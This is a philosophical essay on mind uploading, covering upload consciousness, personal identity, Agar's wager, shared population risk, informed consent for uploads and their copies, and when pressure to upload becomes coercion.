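The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation alone isn't enough. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current lines but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or more like a living thing. An upload would be much more like a brain than today's AI systems are, but no more alive. His view therefore makes it doubtful that an upload would be conscious, but doesn't rule it out as a stricter biological view would.

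Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, call mind uploading incoherent, since "one cannot upload the terrain by copying the map." They defend a form of idealism, on which experience is basic and matter is how it appears from outside. They compare reality to an ocean in which a rock is a passing ripple and a conscious subject is a whirlpool, a pattern that keeps itself separate from the water around it. They think only a living thing does this, because it continually makes its own parts out of raw material and will dissolve if it stops. A computer running an upload doesn't make its own parts, so in their view nobody is there to have the upload's experiences.

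A reader who isn't already an idealist has limited reason to be so sure. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that observation alone can't decide between their metaphysics and its rivals, and they prefer theirs because they find it simpler and more coherent. They also say that an artificial system made of any material could in principle be a subject if it really built and maintained itself, though they know of none that does.

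Many critics of machine consciousness point out that a simulated storm doesn't get the computer wet. Chalmers agrees about storms but replies that a simulated computer really is a computer, because being a computer depends on how a thing's parts are organized, whereas wetness depends on what it is made of. So the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or more like being a computer, and no experiment so far has settled that.

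Most experts in one recent survey side with Chalmers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked them how likely it is that a computer system could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer was 90 percent and the most common was 100 percent. People who study digital minds are probably more inclined than others to think such minds are possible. The question was also about computers in general, and a particular upload could still fail if its makers left out something important.

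### Asking the upload

Uploading some volunteers and asking them how it went would prove little about whether they had survived, because they would say it went well either way. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for later revival, quotes a respondent who said that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving in this way would remain enthusiastic "by definition of faithful emulation". Asking an upload whether it is the same person would prove just as little, since it would remember deciding to upload and would sincerely say yes.

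The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a test of whether a chip can support conscious experience. Surgeons would replace part of a living brain with the chip and ask the patient whether any experience had gone missing. If patients kept reporting a loss, that would be strong evidence that the chip did not support the missing experience. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, call the idea promising but flawed. A report of no loss is much harder to interpret, because a chip that perfectly imitated the replaced tissue would lead the patient to give that report whether or not it supported any experience.

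Agar also suggests that there may be a limit to how fast a process can run and still be conscious. The brain works out the path of a tennis ball or corrects a stumble very fast, and people aren't conscious of it doing so. An upload that thought a million times faster than a person might be well past that limit. Functionalists can reply that speeding up every part of a mind equally leaves its organization unchanged. But if Agar's guess is right, uploads could stay conscious only by giving up one of the main advantages they were supposed to have over biological people.

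Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that people don't know whether such machines would be conscious and won't know before they make them. The first people to decide whether to upload, and possibly everyone after them, will therefore be relying on a theory of consciousness.

### One Dave or two?

Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose brain is scanned without damage and uploaded. If uploads are conscious, there are then two conscious beings: BioDave, who gets up off the table, and DigiDave, who wakes up in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave. He keeps the house, the friends and the bank account, and DigiDave is a copy with some rights of his own.

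If DigiDave isn't Dave when the scan leaves the brain intact, it is hard to see why he would be Dave when the scan destroys it. The computer receives the same data and runs the same program in either case. So destructive scanning seems to kill Dave and replace him with a copy.

Functionalists about consciousness can accept this. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that a simulation could be conscious, but that two systems with the same organization are two instances of a conscious process, just as two similar brains are not one person.

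Whether to accept the argument depends on what makes someone the same person over time. On biological accounts, such as animalism, a person survives only if their brain or body does, so Dave is BioDave and destructive scanning kills him. On psychological accounts, survival depends on memories, character and other mental states continuing in the right way, with later states caused by earlier ones. DigiDave and BioDave both meet this condition, but they can't both be Dave, because they would then have to be the same person, and they soon have different experiences.

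One answer is the closest-continuer theory, which says that a person continues as whoever is most closely connected to them. Dave continues as BioDave if BioDave still exists, and otherwise as DigiDave. Brown (2024) defends this theory in a master's thesis, *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, and concludes that destructive uploading is a form of survival. But the theory makes whether DigiDave is Dave or a copy depend on something outside the computer, such as whether a technician remembers to destroy the brain.

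Researchers also disagree about how much of the body an upload needs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, some worry that a generic simulated body would undermine abilities a person learned with their own, perhaps including a pianist's feel for the keys. Others reply that lasting memories and personality are stored in the brain, and that the rest of the body mostly affects passing states such as mood. If so, a roughly adequate body would do, as long as the emulated brain could adapt to it.

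Philosophers disagree about this. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 34 percent favored a psychological account and 17 percent a biological one. The survey didn't cover uploading, but it did cover a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, which 38 percent considered survival and 31 percent death. Even among those who favored a psychological account, 22 percent considered it death.

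### Parfit's answer

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a person whose two brain hemispheres are transplanted into different bodies, where both go on working well. The original person can't be identical to both of the resulting people, since they are two and the original was one. But either transplant would have counted as survival if the other had failed, and it would be odd if a second success turned the outcome into death. Parfit concludes that what matters is the psychological connection between earlier and later people, which one person can have with two successors, rather than identity. *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) notes that someone who accepts this might be less afraid of death.

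Chalmers thinks the best reply an optimist about uploading can make to the copy case is that Dave may not be identical to DigiDave, but DigiDave gives him everything he had reason to want from survival.

Parfit's view is easier to accept before the scan than after it. Suppose the scan finishes at noon and the man on the table lies awake until one o'clock, when the technician returns to destroy his original brain. On Parfit's view he will lose very little, because DigiDave has everything but that last hour. Most people in his position would still try to leave. They might be wrong about what matters, but anyone who expects to react the same way should hesitate to call the procedure survival just because the brain is usually destroyed too soon for the person to reconsider.

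Parfit's view helps only if the upload is conscious. It also raises awkward questions about property and marriage, because if both Daves have what matters, it isn't clear why BioDave should keep everything.

### Does it help to go slowly?

Chalmers has an argument for survival that doesn't depend on giving up identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It's natural to think that he survives the first month and each month after that. If each month's patient is the same person as the last month's, the patient at the end is Dave. Anyone who denies this has to say that replacing some tiny part of a brain can kill a person, even though people survive the death of brain cells all the time.

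If Dave survives replacement over 100 months, he presumably also survives it over a few hours or a few minutes. Instant replacement is the limit of this series, and it amounts to destructive scanning. So if a person survives gradual replacement, it seems they would survive destructive scanning too.

This conclusion contradicts the one from the copy case, so at least one of the arguments fails. Chalmers thinks a pessimist should say that the person survives gradual replacement because of the intermediate stages. Similarly, a ship stays the same ship if carpenters replace its planks one by one, but not if they build a matching ship in the next dock and burn the first. He warns that the comparison may not apply to people, because what to call a ship seems partly a matter of words, unlike whether a person lives or dies.

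A pessimist could also say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, since it would suggest that the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains is slowly killing us too. He concludes that gradual replacement is very probably a form of survival.

### Schneider and the end of the person

Schneider is much more doubtful. She and Joseph Corabi argued in the symposium on the 2010 paper that destructive uploading breaks a person's path through space and time. Someone could be in Australia in a biological body and a moment later in the United States as an upload, without having been anywhere in between, which they say objects don't do.

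In his reply, Chalmers points out that some objects do jump from one place to another without crossing the space between. He says that Yale University moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713, and imagines that a decree alone moved it. Databases move in much the same way. These examples show that there is no general rule against jumps, but people may not be much like universities. What counts as the university depends partly on what people agree to, while a person's survival doesn't seem to be up to anyone else.

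Corabi and Schneider also argue against gradual uploading. If it preserved a continuous stream of consciousness, they say, someone could gradually upload one brain to two computers at once, but one person can't become two. Chalmers answers that the growing upload stays connected to the remaining brain at every stage, so it is hard to see how two separate uploads could develop. If two did develop, Chalmers would treat the case like Parfit's divided brain.

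In *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, Brenner (2024) gives a more general reason for doubt. He considers whether uploaded people would be souls, computers, patterns or simulated objects, and finds problems with each. He adds that, whatever we are now, copying our mental states into a computer doesn't seem like something that could move us there.

In the Nautilus interview *Would You Have Any Cosmetic Neurology Done?*, Schneider says it is too early to tell whether machines will be conscious, and that people who want to live longer would do better to stick to biological enhancements.

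Convergence adds a danger after the upload. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at every stage. But if an upload kept 95 percent of its memories, tastes and attachments through each year's round of editing, it would have about 8 percent of the originals left after fifty years. No single year would look like a death, but if Parfit is right that psychological connection is what matters, the person who uploaded would by then have lost nearly all of it. A mind that had merged its memories with other people's might have lost it sooner.

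### A bet on survival

Someone deciding whether to upload can't wait for philosophers to agree, so the philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the choice as a bet. He introduced this bet, which he calls Searle's Wager, in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*. To argue that computers can't think, John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese with the help of an English rulebook. People outside would believe the room understood Chinese, but Searle would only be matching symbols without understanding them. On his view, an upload would also talk convincingly without understanding anything.

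Agar compares four outcomes. If Searle is wrong, people who upload get enormous powers, and people who refuse live on with more modest enhancements. If Searle is right, people who upload are dead, and people who refuse live on as before. Agar thinks that even someone 80 percent sure that Searle is wrong should refuse, because the advantage of large enhancements over modest ones doesn't justify a 20 percent chance of death.

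In the book, Agar wrote that the wager requires only a nonzero chance that Searle is right. The philosopher Neil Levy objects in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might cause death can't guide anyone, since it would forbid far too much, including crossing the road. Levy also argues, according to IEET, the website of a think tank on emerging technologies, that a tiny risk can outweigh everything else only if the stakes are infinite, as they were in Pascal's wager about God. In the 2011 article, Agar accepts that the stakes here are finite and that the probabilities therefore matter.

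His argument still depends on the benefits of uploading being fairly small, and he gives two reasons to think they are. First, people get less from each extra gain. A one-in-ten chance of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million are worth the same on average, but most people would take the first, because $1 million already buys much of what they want. Health, a very long life and a better memory might also satisfy most of people's current desires. Second, radical enhancement could change what people care about. Parents would be as horrified to learn that they would soon stop wanting to protect their children as to learn that they would soon be unable to.

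As *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011) explains, the wager compares the expected payoff of uploading with that of refusing. For someone who only wants to survive, the comparison is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a person survives the procedure, *q* the chance that the upload then survives in a world of powerful AIs, and *s* the chance that the same person would survive by staying biological. Uploading gives the better chance only if

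*p* × *q* > *s*.

A person survives the procedure only if the emulation is accurate, conscious, and the same person as the original. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each condition, given the ones before it, should put the chance of survival, *p*, at about 73 percent.

Agar expects *s* to be high. He thinks doctors will probably learn to extend life faster than people age before anyone learns to upload, so candidates for uploading will be healthy and could lose centuries of life. He makes an exception for people dying of an untreatable condition. If their *s* is 5 percent, even a poor chance of surviving by uploading is worth taking.

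Displacement by AI could put everyone in the position of those patients. If biological people have only an even chance of surviving, then *s* is 50 percent, and uploading is the better bet at Agar's own figure of 80 percent for *p*, as long as uploads are safe afterwards. But if uploads have only a 60 percent chance of surviving competition with AIs, *p* × *q* is 48 percent and staying biological is slightly better. So the wager shows how much worse staying biological has to be before uploading makes sense, but it doesn't by itself refute the case for convergence. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

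The inequality leaves out how good the life would be. People who expected an upload's life to be wonderful could reasonably accept a lower chance of having it. But that life might also be worse than death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions that a mind could end up on an operating system controlled by someone who didn't care about its interests. The survey notes that this may be more alarming to people who believe the upload would really be them.

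It also leaves out the option of waiting. A person who stays biological this year can usually upload next year, but slicing a brain can't be undone. Waiting would help with engineering failures, because the first bad uploads would presumably act strangely. It would help much less with the question of consciousness, since uploads that lacked consciousness would act the same as those that had it.

The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth makes the opposite bet. In *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, he imagines our grandchildren looking back sadly on a generation that could have lived on through brain preservation and uploading, but died because it couldn't accept that people are physical machines. He is right that refusing is also a bet, and that someone who refuses because of a false theory could die as a result. But many people accept that they are physical machines and still doubt that a copy of the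 machine would be them.

### When everyone makes the same bet

An 80 percent chance of surviving is like the odds of a dangerous operation for one person, but it can mean something quite different for a whole population.

In an ordinary operation with a 20 percent death rate, patients mostly die for separate reasons, such as a clot or an infection. If ten people have the operation, the chance that all ten die is about one in ten million. If eight billion have it, about 1.6 billion die and the rest recover.

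Unlike the risks of the operation, the main risks of uploading are shared by everyone. If consciousness requires a living body, no upload has any experiences. If a scanned copy is never the same person as the original, nobody survives being scanned. Suppose each person has an 80 percent chance of being preserved, and the theory behind uploading is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone. Uploading all eight billion people then has an 80 percent chance of preserving everyone and a 20 percent chance of losing everyone. The expected number of survivors is still 6.4 billion, the same as for the operation.

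Keeping some people biological reduces the chance of losing everyone, even if those people are individually in more danger. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 percent chance that AI will wipe out all biological people, that uploads are safe from it, and that whether this happens is independent of whether uploading works.

| What people do | Chance that nobody survives | Expected survivors |
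|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads | 20% | 6.4 billion |
| Everyone stays biological | 50% | 4 billion |
| Half upload, half stay | 10% | 5.2 billion |
| 99% upload, 1% stay | 10% | 6.38 billion |

If even 1 percent of people stay biological, everyone dies only if uploading fails and AI also wipes out the biological people. The chance of that is 10 percent, half the risk if everyone uploaded. But the 80 million who stay each have a 50 percent chance of surviving, compared with 80 percent if they had uploaded, so on average 24 million more people die.

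Someone who cares only about how many people survive would therefore want everyone to upload. The case for keeping some people biological depends on thinking that losing everyone is much worse than losing almost everyone, because nobody would be left to have children, correct the mistake or carry anything on. People with further-loss views would agree, but would worry less if uploading failed only because the uploads were new people, since eight billion conscious minds would still exist.

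Using several methods of uploading would spread some of the risk. If copying kills people and gradual replacement doesn't, those who chose gradual replacement would survive. But every method ends with a mind in a computer, so using several wouldn't help if computers can't be conscious. Only people who kept their biological brains would be protected against that.

Keeping a minority of people biological would preserve some conscious people if uploads were not conscious, but it would not show whether they were. Uploads that felt nothing would still write to their relatives, celebrate birthdays and say how glad they were to have uploaded. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and family who are partly uploaded and behaving normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He may well be right, but people would be just as convinced if the uploads felt nothing. The minority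 would have to last for generations without any sign that it was needed, while everyday life seemed to show that uploading was safe.

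## Can anyone give informed consent to uploading?

People may take great risks with their own lives, so doubt about surviving doesn't by itself make uploading wrong. But somebody has to carry out the procedure, and medical ethics requires that the patient have the capacity to decide, understand what might happen, be free from pressure and, in research, be able to withdraw consent. Competition from AI could put heavy pressure on people to upload, but the other three conditions would be hard to meet even without that pressure.

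The World Medical Association's *WMA Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) is the leading international standard for the ethics of medical research on human participants. The latest revision treats consent as an ongoing process, according to Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024). Participants in a drug trial can stop taking the pills, but a person being uploaded cannot withdraw once technicians start slicing the brain, and the upload is the only one who might object afterward.

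### What volunteers would have to understand

A surgeon can usually tell a patient how earlier patients fared, but the first person to consider uploading would have no previous cases to learn from. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whom to upload first and concede that nobody could give volunteers a complete list of the risks. They also want each volunteer to prove they understand every aspect of the consent form. This is still possible, because a volunteer can fully understand a form that admits some risks are unknown. An honest form would say that the upload might experience nothing or be someone else, and that nobody would find out.

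Many volunteers might not believe the main risk, though. Someone who is certain of waking up in the computer hasn't taken in that they might not, even if they can recite the consent form. A clinic could ask each candidate to explain the strongest argument that they wouldn't survive. This check would matter because the first volunteers will probably be those with the fewest doubts. Feygin and colleagues want one round of tests to be "a bit long and tedious" to put off anyone who isn't keen enough, which might screen out even more of the people with doubts.

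According to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg's 2014 paper *Ethics of brain emulations* argues that if the scan destroys the brain, making the emulation is equivalent to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. Most countries that allow assisted dying restrict it to people who are gravely ill or suffering badly. A dying person who uploads gives up little, but a healthy forty-year-old would be agreeing to what may be death, and a doctor could reasonably refuse to help.

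### What later volunteers would learn

In most medical trials, the first patients know little about the risks, and later patients learn from what happens to them. The first uploads could likewise tell later volunteers a good deal about lost memories, pain or bad treatment. But a faithful copy would claim to have survived whether or not the original person had, so volunteers couldn't learn from its reports whether they would survive.

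Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, shows how little the report is worth:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of the report if people survive ÷ chance of the report if they don't)

An upload would be just as likely to report being content whether or not the original person survived, so such reports don't change the odds of survival. A candidate who thinks there is an even chance that people survive uploading should still think so after hearing from a thousand contented uploads. A complaint could be more informative, because it might reveal that the engineers had left something out.

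Sandberg is more hopeful about testimony. He told Live Science that reasoning alone won't resolve the matter, but that researchers will start to get philosophically relevant information once they can ask a human emulation whether it feels conscious and is in pain. He is most convincing about pain, because an emulation that says it is suffering gives researchers a reason to stop, whatever they believe about machine consciousness. A claim to be conscious has the same problem as a claim to have survived.

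### Preparing the first volunteers

Feygin and colleagues base their procedure on earlier projects in which people did something for the first time. They take from NASA the rule that candidates must be volunteers and the idea of a long preparation. Early astronauts went through a one-year program with about 570 hours of classes. Candidates for uploading would live with each other and the research team for as long as the project could support them, which would give them time to understand what they were agreeing to and to drop out. If someone regretted it after being uploaded, ethical rules might forbid anyone to turn the emulation off.

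The Human Genome Project, which mapped the human genetic sequence, barred its laboratory staff from donating DNA because they might have felt pressed to donate and their identities would have been harder to keep secret. For uploading, Feygin and colleagues would extend the ban to relatives, partly because a team could not stay objective while emulating a friend or a brother. The ban is sensible, but it would stop a research team from developing the technology and then uploading itself to work on AI safety, which is one of the better reasons for uploading early.

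People who gave DNA to the project could not remove it from the public database afterward. Feygin and colleagues ask whether a person could retract an upload that was already living as a separate individual. They say researchers must deal with this before choosing volunteers, but they don't solve it. Destructive scanning would leave no volunteer to withdraw. If the volunteer were still alive, withdrawing would mean deleting somebody else, who may want to go on living.

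Uploading also affects the privacy of people other than the volunteer. If a woman once told her brother about an affair, his upload knows about it, and so may the staff who study the upload. Feygin and colleagues suggest extending informed consent to close relatives. Taken literally, that might give every close relative a veto, which people don't have over a memoir. Keeping the upload's memories private would be better protection. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Sandberg's proposal to encrypt emulations and give the emulated person legal protection or ownership of the hardware.

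The scan itself also needs protection. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) notes that the revised declaration calls for consent to the storage and "foreseeable secondary use" of identifiable data. For a brain scan, that use would most obviously be running it again.

### Damaged emulations

Zanichelli and colleagues treat a running emulation as a test of everything that went into it. Researchers see where it goes wrong, collect better data and build an improved version. This is a good way to emulate a fly, but if researchers did the same with a human brain, each version they discarded might be an injured person.

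Sandberg warned Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes him as saying, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." A volunteer can accept the risk of waking up damaged, but it is much less clear that they can authorize a laboratory to make several damaged minds from the same scan before it produces one that works.

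In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe how badly uploading could go even if every volunteer agreed. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the scans of thousands of eager volunteers. She begins as an average of their brains, barely able to think, and becomes coherent after millions of years of simulated trial and error. To make her safe, the company tricks her into believing she has escaped, watches what she does, erases her memory and adjusts her mind until she does what it wants. It then runs copies of her through about ten billion subjective years of further tests and sells her labor.

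Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which this plausibly wrongs Emma, including destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing and confinement. They also consider whether OpenMind could avoid these wrongs by getting her consent. It can't get her consent before the process that makes her able to give it. Her consent could not be informed, since the tests depend on deceiving her. It also might not last, because the process keeps changing her psychology. And consent to something harmful that mainly benefits other people needs especially strong evidence, as when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

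An upload of one person would begin in a better position than Emma, with settled values and a memory of volunteering. But if developers put it through the same tests, the problems of deception and changing values would return. Psychologists sometimes deceive volunteers who have agreed to it, but they usually explain what they did after an hour or so, whereas an upload might live for centuries without getting an explanation.

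Emma might experience nothing, in which case nobody would have suffered. Bradley and Saad answer that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to assign a probability below 1 percent to her having interests like an ordinary human's. At 1 percent, ten billion subjective years of testing have the expected weight of 100 million years of a person's life. Most of the experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* would probably give a much higher probability. A laboratory that is only half sure its uploads are conscious therefore can't promise volunteers that they will survive, and it can't treat the uploads as equipment.

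Sandberg advises assuming that emulations feel what their originals would feel. For emulated animals, he suggests giving virtual painkillers or leaving out the pain system. Bradley and Saad doubt that these measures would be enough for a human emulation, because removing the pain system could damage the rest of the mind and early versions might suffer in ways that neuroscientists couldn't recognize. They add that a company has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself.

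### Who consents for the upload?

If the upload is the same person as the original, the original's consent covers it, just as a patient's consent to surgery still applies when they wake up. If the upload is a new person, it never consented, even though it remembers the original's signing of the form as its own.

Suppose a woman pays for a non-destructive scan by promising that her upload will do twenty years of bookkeeping. After the scan she goes home, and the upload wakes up owing twenty years of work. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation is legally bound by a contract it had no part in signing, and whether researchers could ethically terminate one that stopped working. It would be hard to justify holding the upload to the contract. If it is a new person, its original has sold somebody else's labor. If it counts as her, then both made the promise, and it is unfair that only one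 has to keep it.

Another approach is to let a third party consent. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* proposes an ethics committee that has the new mind's best interests at heart and is not primarily concerned with the experiment's success. The article argues that nobody can agree to their own birth, so someone always has to consent for a newborn, and parents do so implicitly. The comparison is partly fair, but parents can't normally be sure before conception that their child will be in debt to a company or dependent on it. A committee would know if the new mind was going to owe a company money or run on its servers, and it could refuse consent until the company changed the terms.

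Chomanski thinks the conditions an emulation faces after its creation matter most. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a person with a good chance of a decent life, on the condition that a man called Balthasar gets a remote control that can alter that person's personality or kill them. It would be permissible for Balthasar to accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In our world, it depends on whether institutions would stop him from abusing the device. An upload's operator would have much the same power. Airline passengers also trust other people with their lives, but they choose to, and Chomanski points out that an emulation can't choose before it exists.

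Chomanski finds little evidence that ethics boards protect research subjects well, and he fears that interest groups would capture any licensing system. He would rather let emulations use their earnings to buy protection from competing agencies or from governments that want them as taxpayers. That might work for a prosperous emulation that was free to move, but it would do little for one whose operator had cut it off from the network, or one that couldn't earn much because AIs did the same work more cheaply.

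It would help to ask the upload, soon after it wakes and before anyone edits it, whether it wants to continue. It could then refuse any obligation its original took on. Lenders would therefore stop accepting an upload's future work as payment, and fewer people could afford the procedure, but otherwise people could pay with somebody else's labor. The upload would still have had no say in whether it was made.

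### Copies that remember agreeing

Copying an upload makes the problem of consent worse. Suppose an upload agrees on Monday to let a laboratory make nine copies of it, put them through a painful experiment and delete them. On Tuesday ten minds remember agreeing, and nine of them face the experiment. Each of the nine may feel that it agreed to have this done to someone else. If an upload and all its copies each allow one copy of themselves per round, then after ten rounds 1,024 minds remember giving the same original consent.

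Sandberg asks whether an upload could ethically volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment if the laboratory restored it from a backup afterward. He told Live Science that current rules on self-experimentation forbid this, though ideas about acceptable risk have changed before. He thinks losing only the memories since the last backup might be a partial death, less bad than an ordinary one. He may be right about the death, but restoring a backup doesn't undo the pain, and it doesn't compensate a copy that spent its whole separate existence in the experiment.

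The safest rule would be to ask every copy for consent again once it exists. But asking could take up most of the life of a copy made for a ten-minute task, and an employer would choose an upload whose copies always agree.

### The right to be switched off

Patients can refuse life support, and an upload should presumably be able to refuse to run. To be of much use, that right would have to cover stored copies as well. In practice, the upload might need the operator's help to shut down, and it could never be sure that the operator had destroyed every backup.

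If an upload asked to die during a bad week, its operator could pause it, which isn't possible with a patient, and delete it only if it repeated the request later. But a paused upload couldn't ask to be woken, so someone else would have to decide when to wake it. If the upload kept asking to die, the operator would also have to resist editing the wish away. The edited upload would say it was glad to be alive, but no one could treat that as its own change of mind.

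The hardest cases are damaged uploads that can't say what they want. Sandberg told Live Science that it might be unethical to shut them down, and that it is unclear whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version. Suppose a man left instructions to delete any upload of him that couldn't recognize his wife, and the upload doesn't know her but enjoys music and wants to hear more. Doctors face similar conflicts over patients with dementia who seem content with lives they once dreaded. If the upload may be a different person, the man's instructions have even less authority over it.

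### Children and people who can't decide

Feygin and colleagues suggest a minimum age of 21 for the first volunteers. Parents can usually consent to risky treatment for a dying child, so uploading might be defensible if the child had no other chance. A healthy child would do better to grow up and then decide. Parents who feared AI might say that waiting was no longer safe, but they would need to be much surer than anyone now is that uploading preserves the person.

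Children would face an extra risk. If an emulation's rules for learning were slightly wrong, an adult upload might drift from its original personality, but an uploaded six-year-old might never develop an adult mind.

A faithful emulation of someone with advanced dementia would have dementia too. Engineers would have to repair it, guessing at much of what the disease had erased. The person could have consented years earlier, while still able to, and named the stage at which to scan. People who never had the capacity to decide depend on guardians, who can normally accept a serious risk for them only if it might benefit them. Survival would certainly be a benefit, but a guardian would be risking another person's life on a theory about the mind that the person could not accept or reject.

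### People whose brains are already preserved

Kenneth Hayworth wants doctors to offer brain preservation to terminal patients, who might be scanned and emulated long afterward. *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self* (Hayworth, 2018) discusses whether safeguards are possible when nobody will know for decades or centuries whether the procedure worked. A patient can consent to preservation now, but strangers will choose the method of revival.

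The Cryonics Archive's *Revival of Alcor Patients* lists three possible ways to revive people the company Alcor has frozen: repairing the tissue in place, scanning and restoring it, or scanning it to make a whole brain emulation. Someone who hoped for the first might be appalled by the third. Even supporters of emulation can have conditions, and *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* mentions conditions about the emulation's accuracy and the material it runs on. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap, reports a related dispute over whether reproducing the brain's computations is enough or whether the hardware must have the same causal interactions as a brain.

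Once a patient's brain is in storage, nobody can ask for their consent without first making the upload, and by then it would be too late to refuse. Preservation contracts could at least record which methods a patient accepts, who may run the upload and whether anyone may copy it. If a patient left no instructions, the custodians should leave the brain in storage for as long as storage is safe. If storage were about to fail, uploading would be more like emergency treatment of an unconscious patient, and someone who paid for preservation in the hope of living again would probably want the custodians to try.

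Someone would still have to be the first person uploaded. Cryonics Archive says researchers will need to test any revival method on human subjects before using it on preserved patients, and expects ethical rules to force them to rely heavily on simulations and emulations. But if those emulations are conscious, the reasons for protecting human subjects apply equally to them.

### Other irreversible choices

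People consent to irreversible things whose outcome they can't foresee. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an earlier essay by Hayworth, describes a man who refuses an operation because surgeons would have to cool him and stop his brain activity, and he believes he would not survive the interruption. Surgeons do perform such operations, and Hayworth says a doctor today would point to the hundreds of patients who have gone on to lead high-functioning lives. The first patients had no such reports, yet few people would say their consent was invalid.

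This is a good answer to anyone who thinks consent requires a complete list of risks. But reports from surgical patients are convincing because the patients still have their original brains, and everyone agrees that living human brains can be conscious. An upload's report comes from a machine, and part of what the candidate wants to know is whether such machines have experiences. The surgeons' first patients also risked only their own lives, whereas a failed upload might be a new person in pain.

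The philosopher L. A. Paul offers a different comparison in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. She argues that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned in any other way, and also change what they care about. Her examples include having a first child and, as a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. Friends who are already vampires recommend it, but becoming vampires changed their preferences. People can't work out beforehand how much they would value such a life, so Paul suggests deciding partly by whether they want to discover what it is like and who they would become.

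People can validly consent to becoming parents without knowing what parenthood will be like, so not knowing what life as an upload would be like is no reason to forbid uploading. But L. A. Paul's suggestion that people can make such choices in order to discover what the new life is like assumes that they will be there to discover it. Someone who uploads out of curiosity may not survive to find out anything, so the consent form has to state that possibility first. A clinic that sold uploading as a way to go on living would be asking people to consent to something it couldn't promise.

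## When does pressure to upload become coercion?

A person could understand everything on the consent form and still sign it only because staying biological had become unbearable. Whether that person has agreed freely depends partly on what coercion is, which philosophers dispute. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes physical coercion, in which one person pushes or confines another, from volitional coercion, which usually works through threats. Strapping someone into a scanner would clearly be coercion, but it is harder to tell whether people who walk into the clinic themselves have been coerced.

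### Threats, offers and baselines

Most recent work on coercion starts from Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarizes. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that he will cut off her heating unless she uploads. On Nozick's account, he coerces her if he wants to stop her staying biological, she believes he will do what he says, the prospect of losing her heating makes staying biological less attractive to her than uploading, and she uploads partly to avoid that loss. If she stays biological despite the threat, he has only tried to coerce her.

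A landlord who says he will cut off a tenant's heating unless she uploads is making a threat. If she refuses, she will be worse off than in the normal or expected course of events, which is Nozick's baseline, because tenants normally have heating. A clinic that will upload her for free is making an offer, because she loses nothing by refusing, and offers don't normally coerce.

Telling a threat from an offer is difficult when the normal course of events is itself wrong. Nozick imagines an owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick uses whichever baseline the victim prefers. The slave would rather not face beatings at all, so the owner is threatening him.

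Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* defines coercion partly in moral terms. Someone coerces you if they propose to make you worse off than you ought to be, usually by violating your rights, and you have no reasonable choice but to give in. This explains why a boss who says "sleep with me or I'll fire you" coerces an employee, but one who says "do your job or I'll fire you" doesn't.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, thinks this gets the order wrong. People object to coercion because it takes away freedom, so they shouldn't have to settle everyone's rights before they can recognize it. He argues that an offer can coerce if the person making it actively keeps the other from something better. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island where all the jobs are terrible, and then offers him one. The owner of the island's other factory, who had no part in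 the kidnapping, makes the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him.

### When there is no acceptable alternative

The man on the beach will starve if he turns down both jobs, no matter who brought him there. Olsaretti, in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, holds that a choice isn't voluntary if someone makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. She judges acceptability by an objective standard of well-being, and thinks we shouldn't hold people responsible for such choices. Her test doesn't require anyone to be at fault. Under it, someone who had always wanted to upload would still be choosing voluntarily after life outside had become unbearable, because they wouldn't be uploading for lack of an acceptable alternative.

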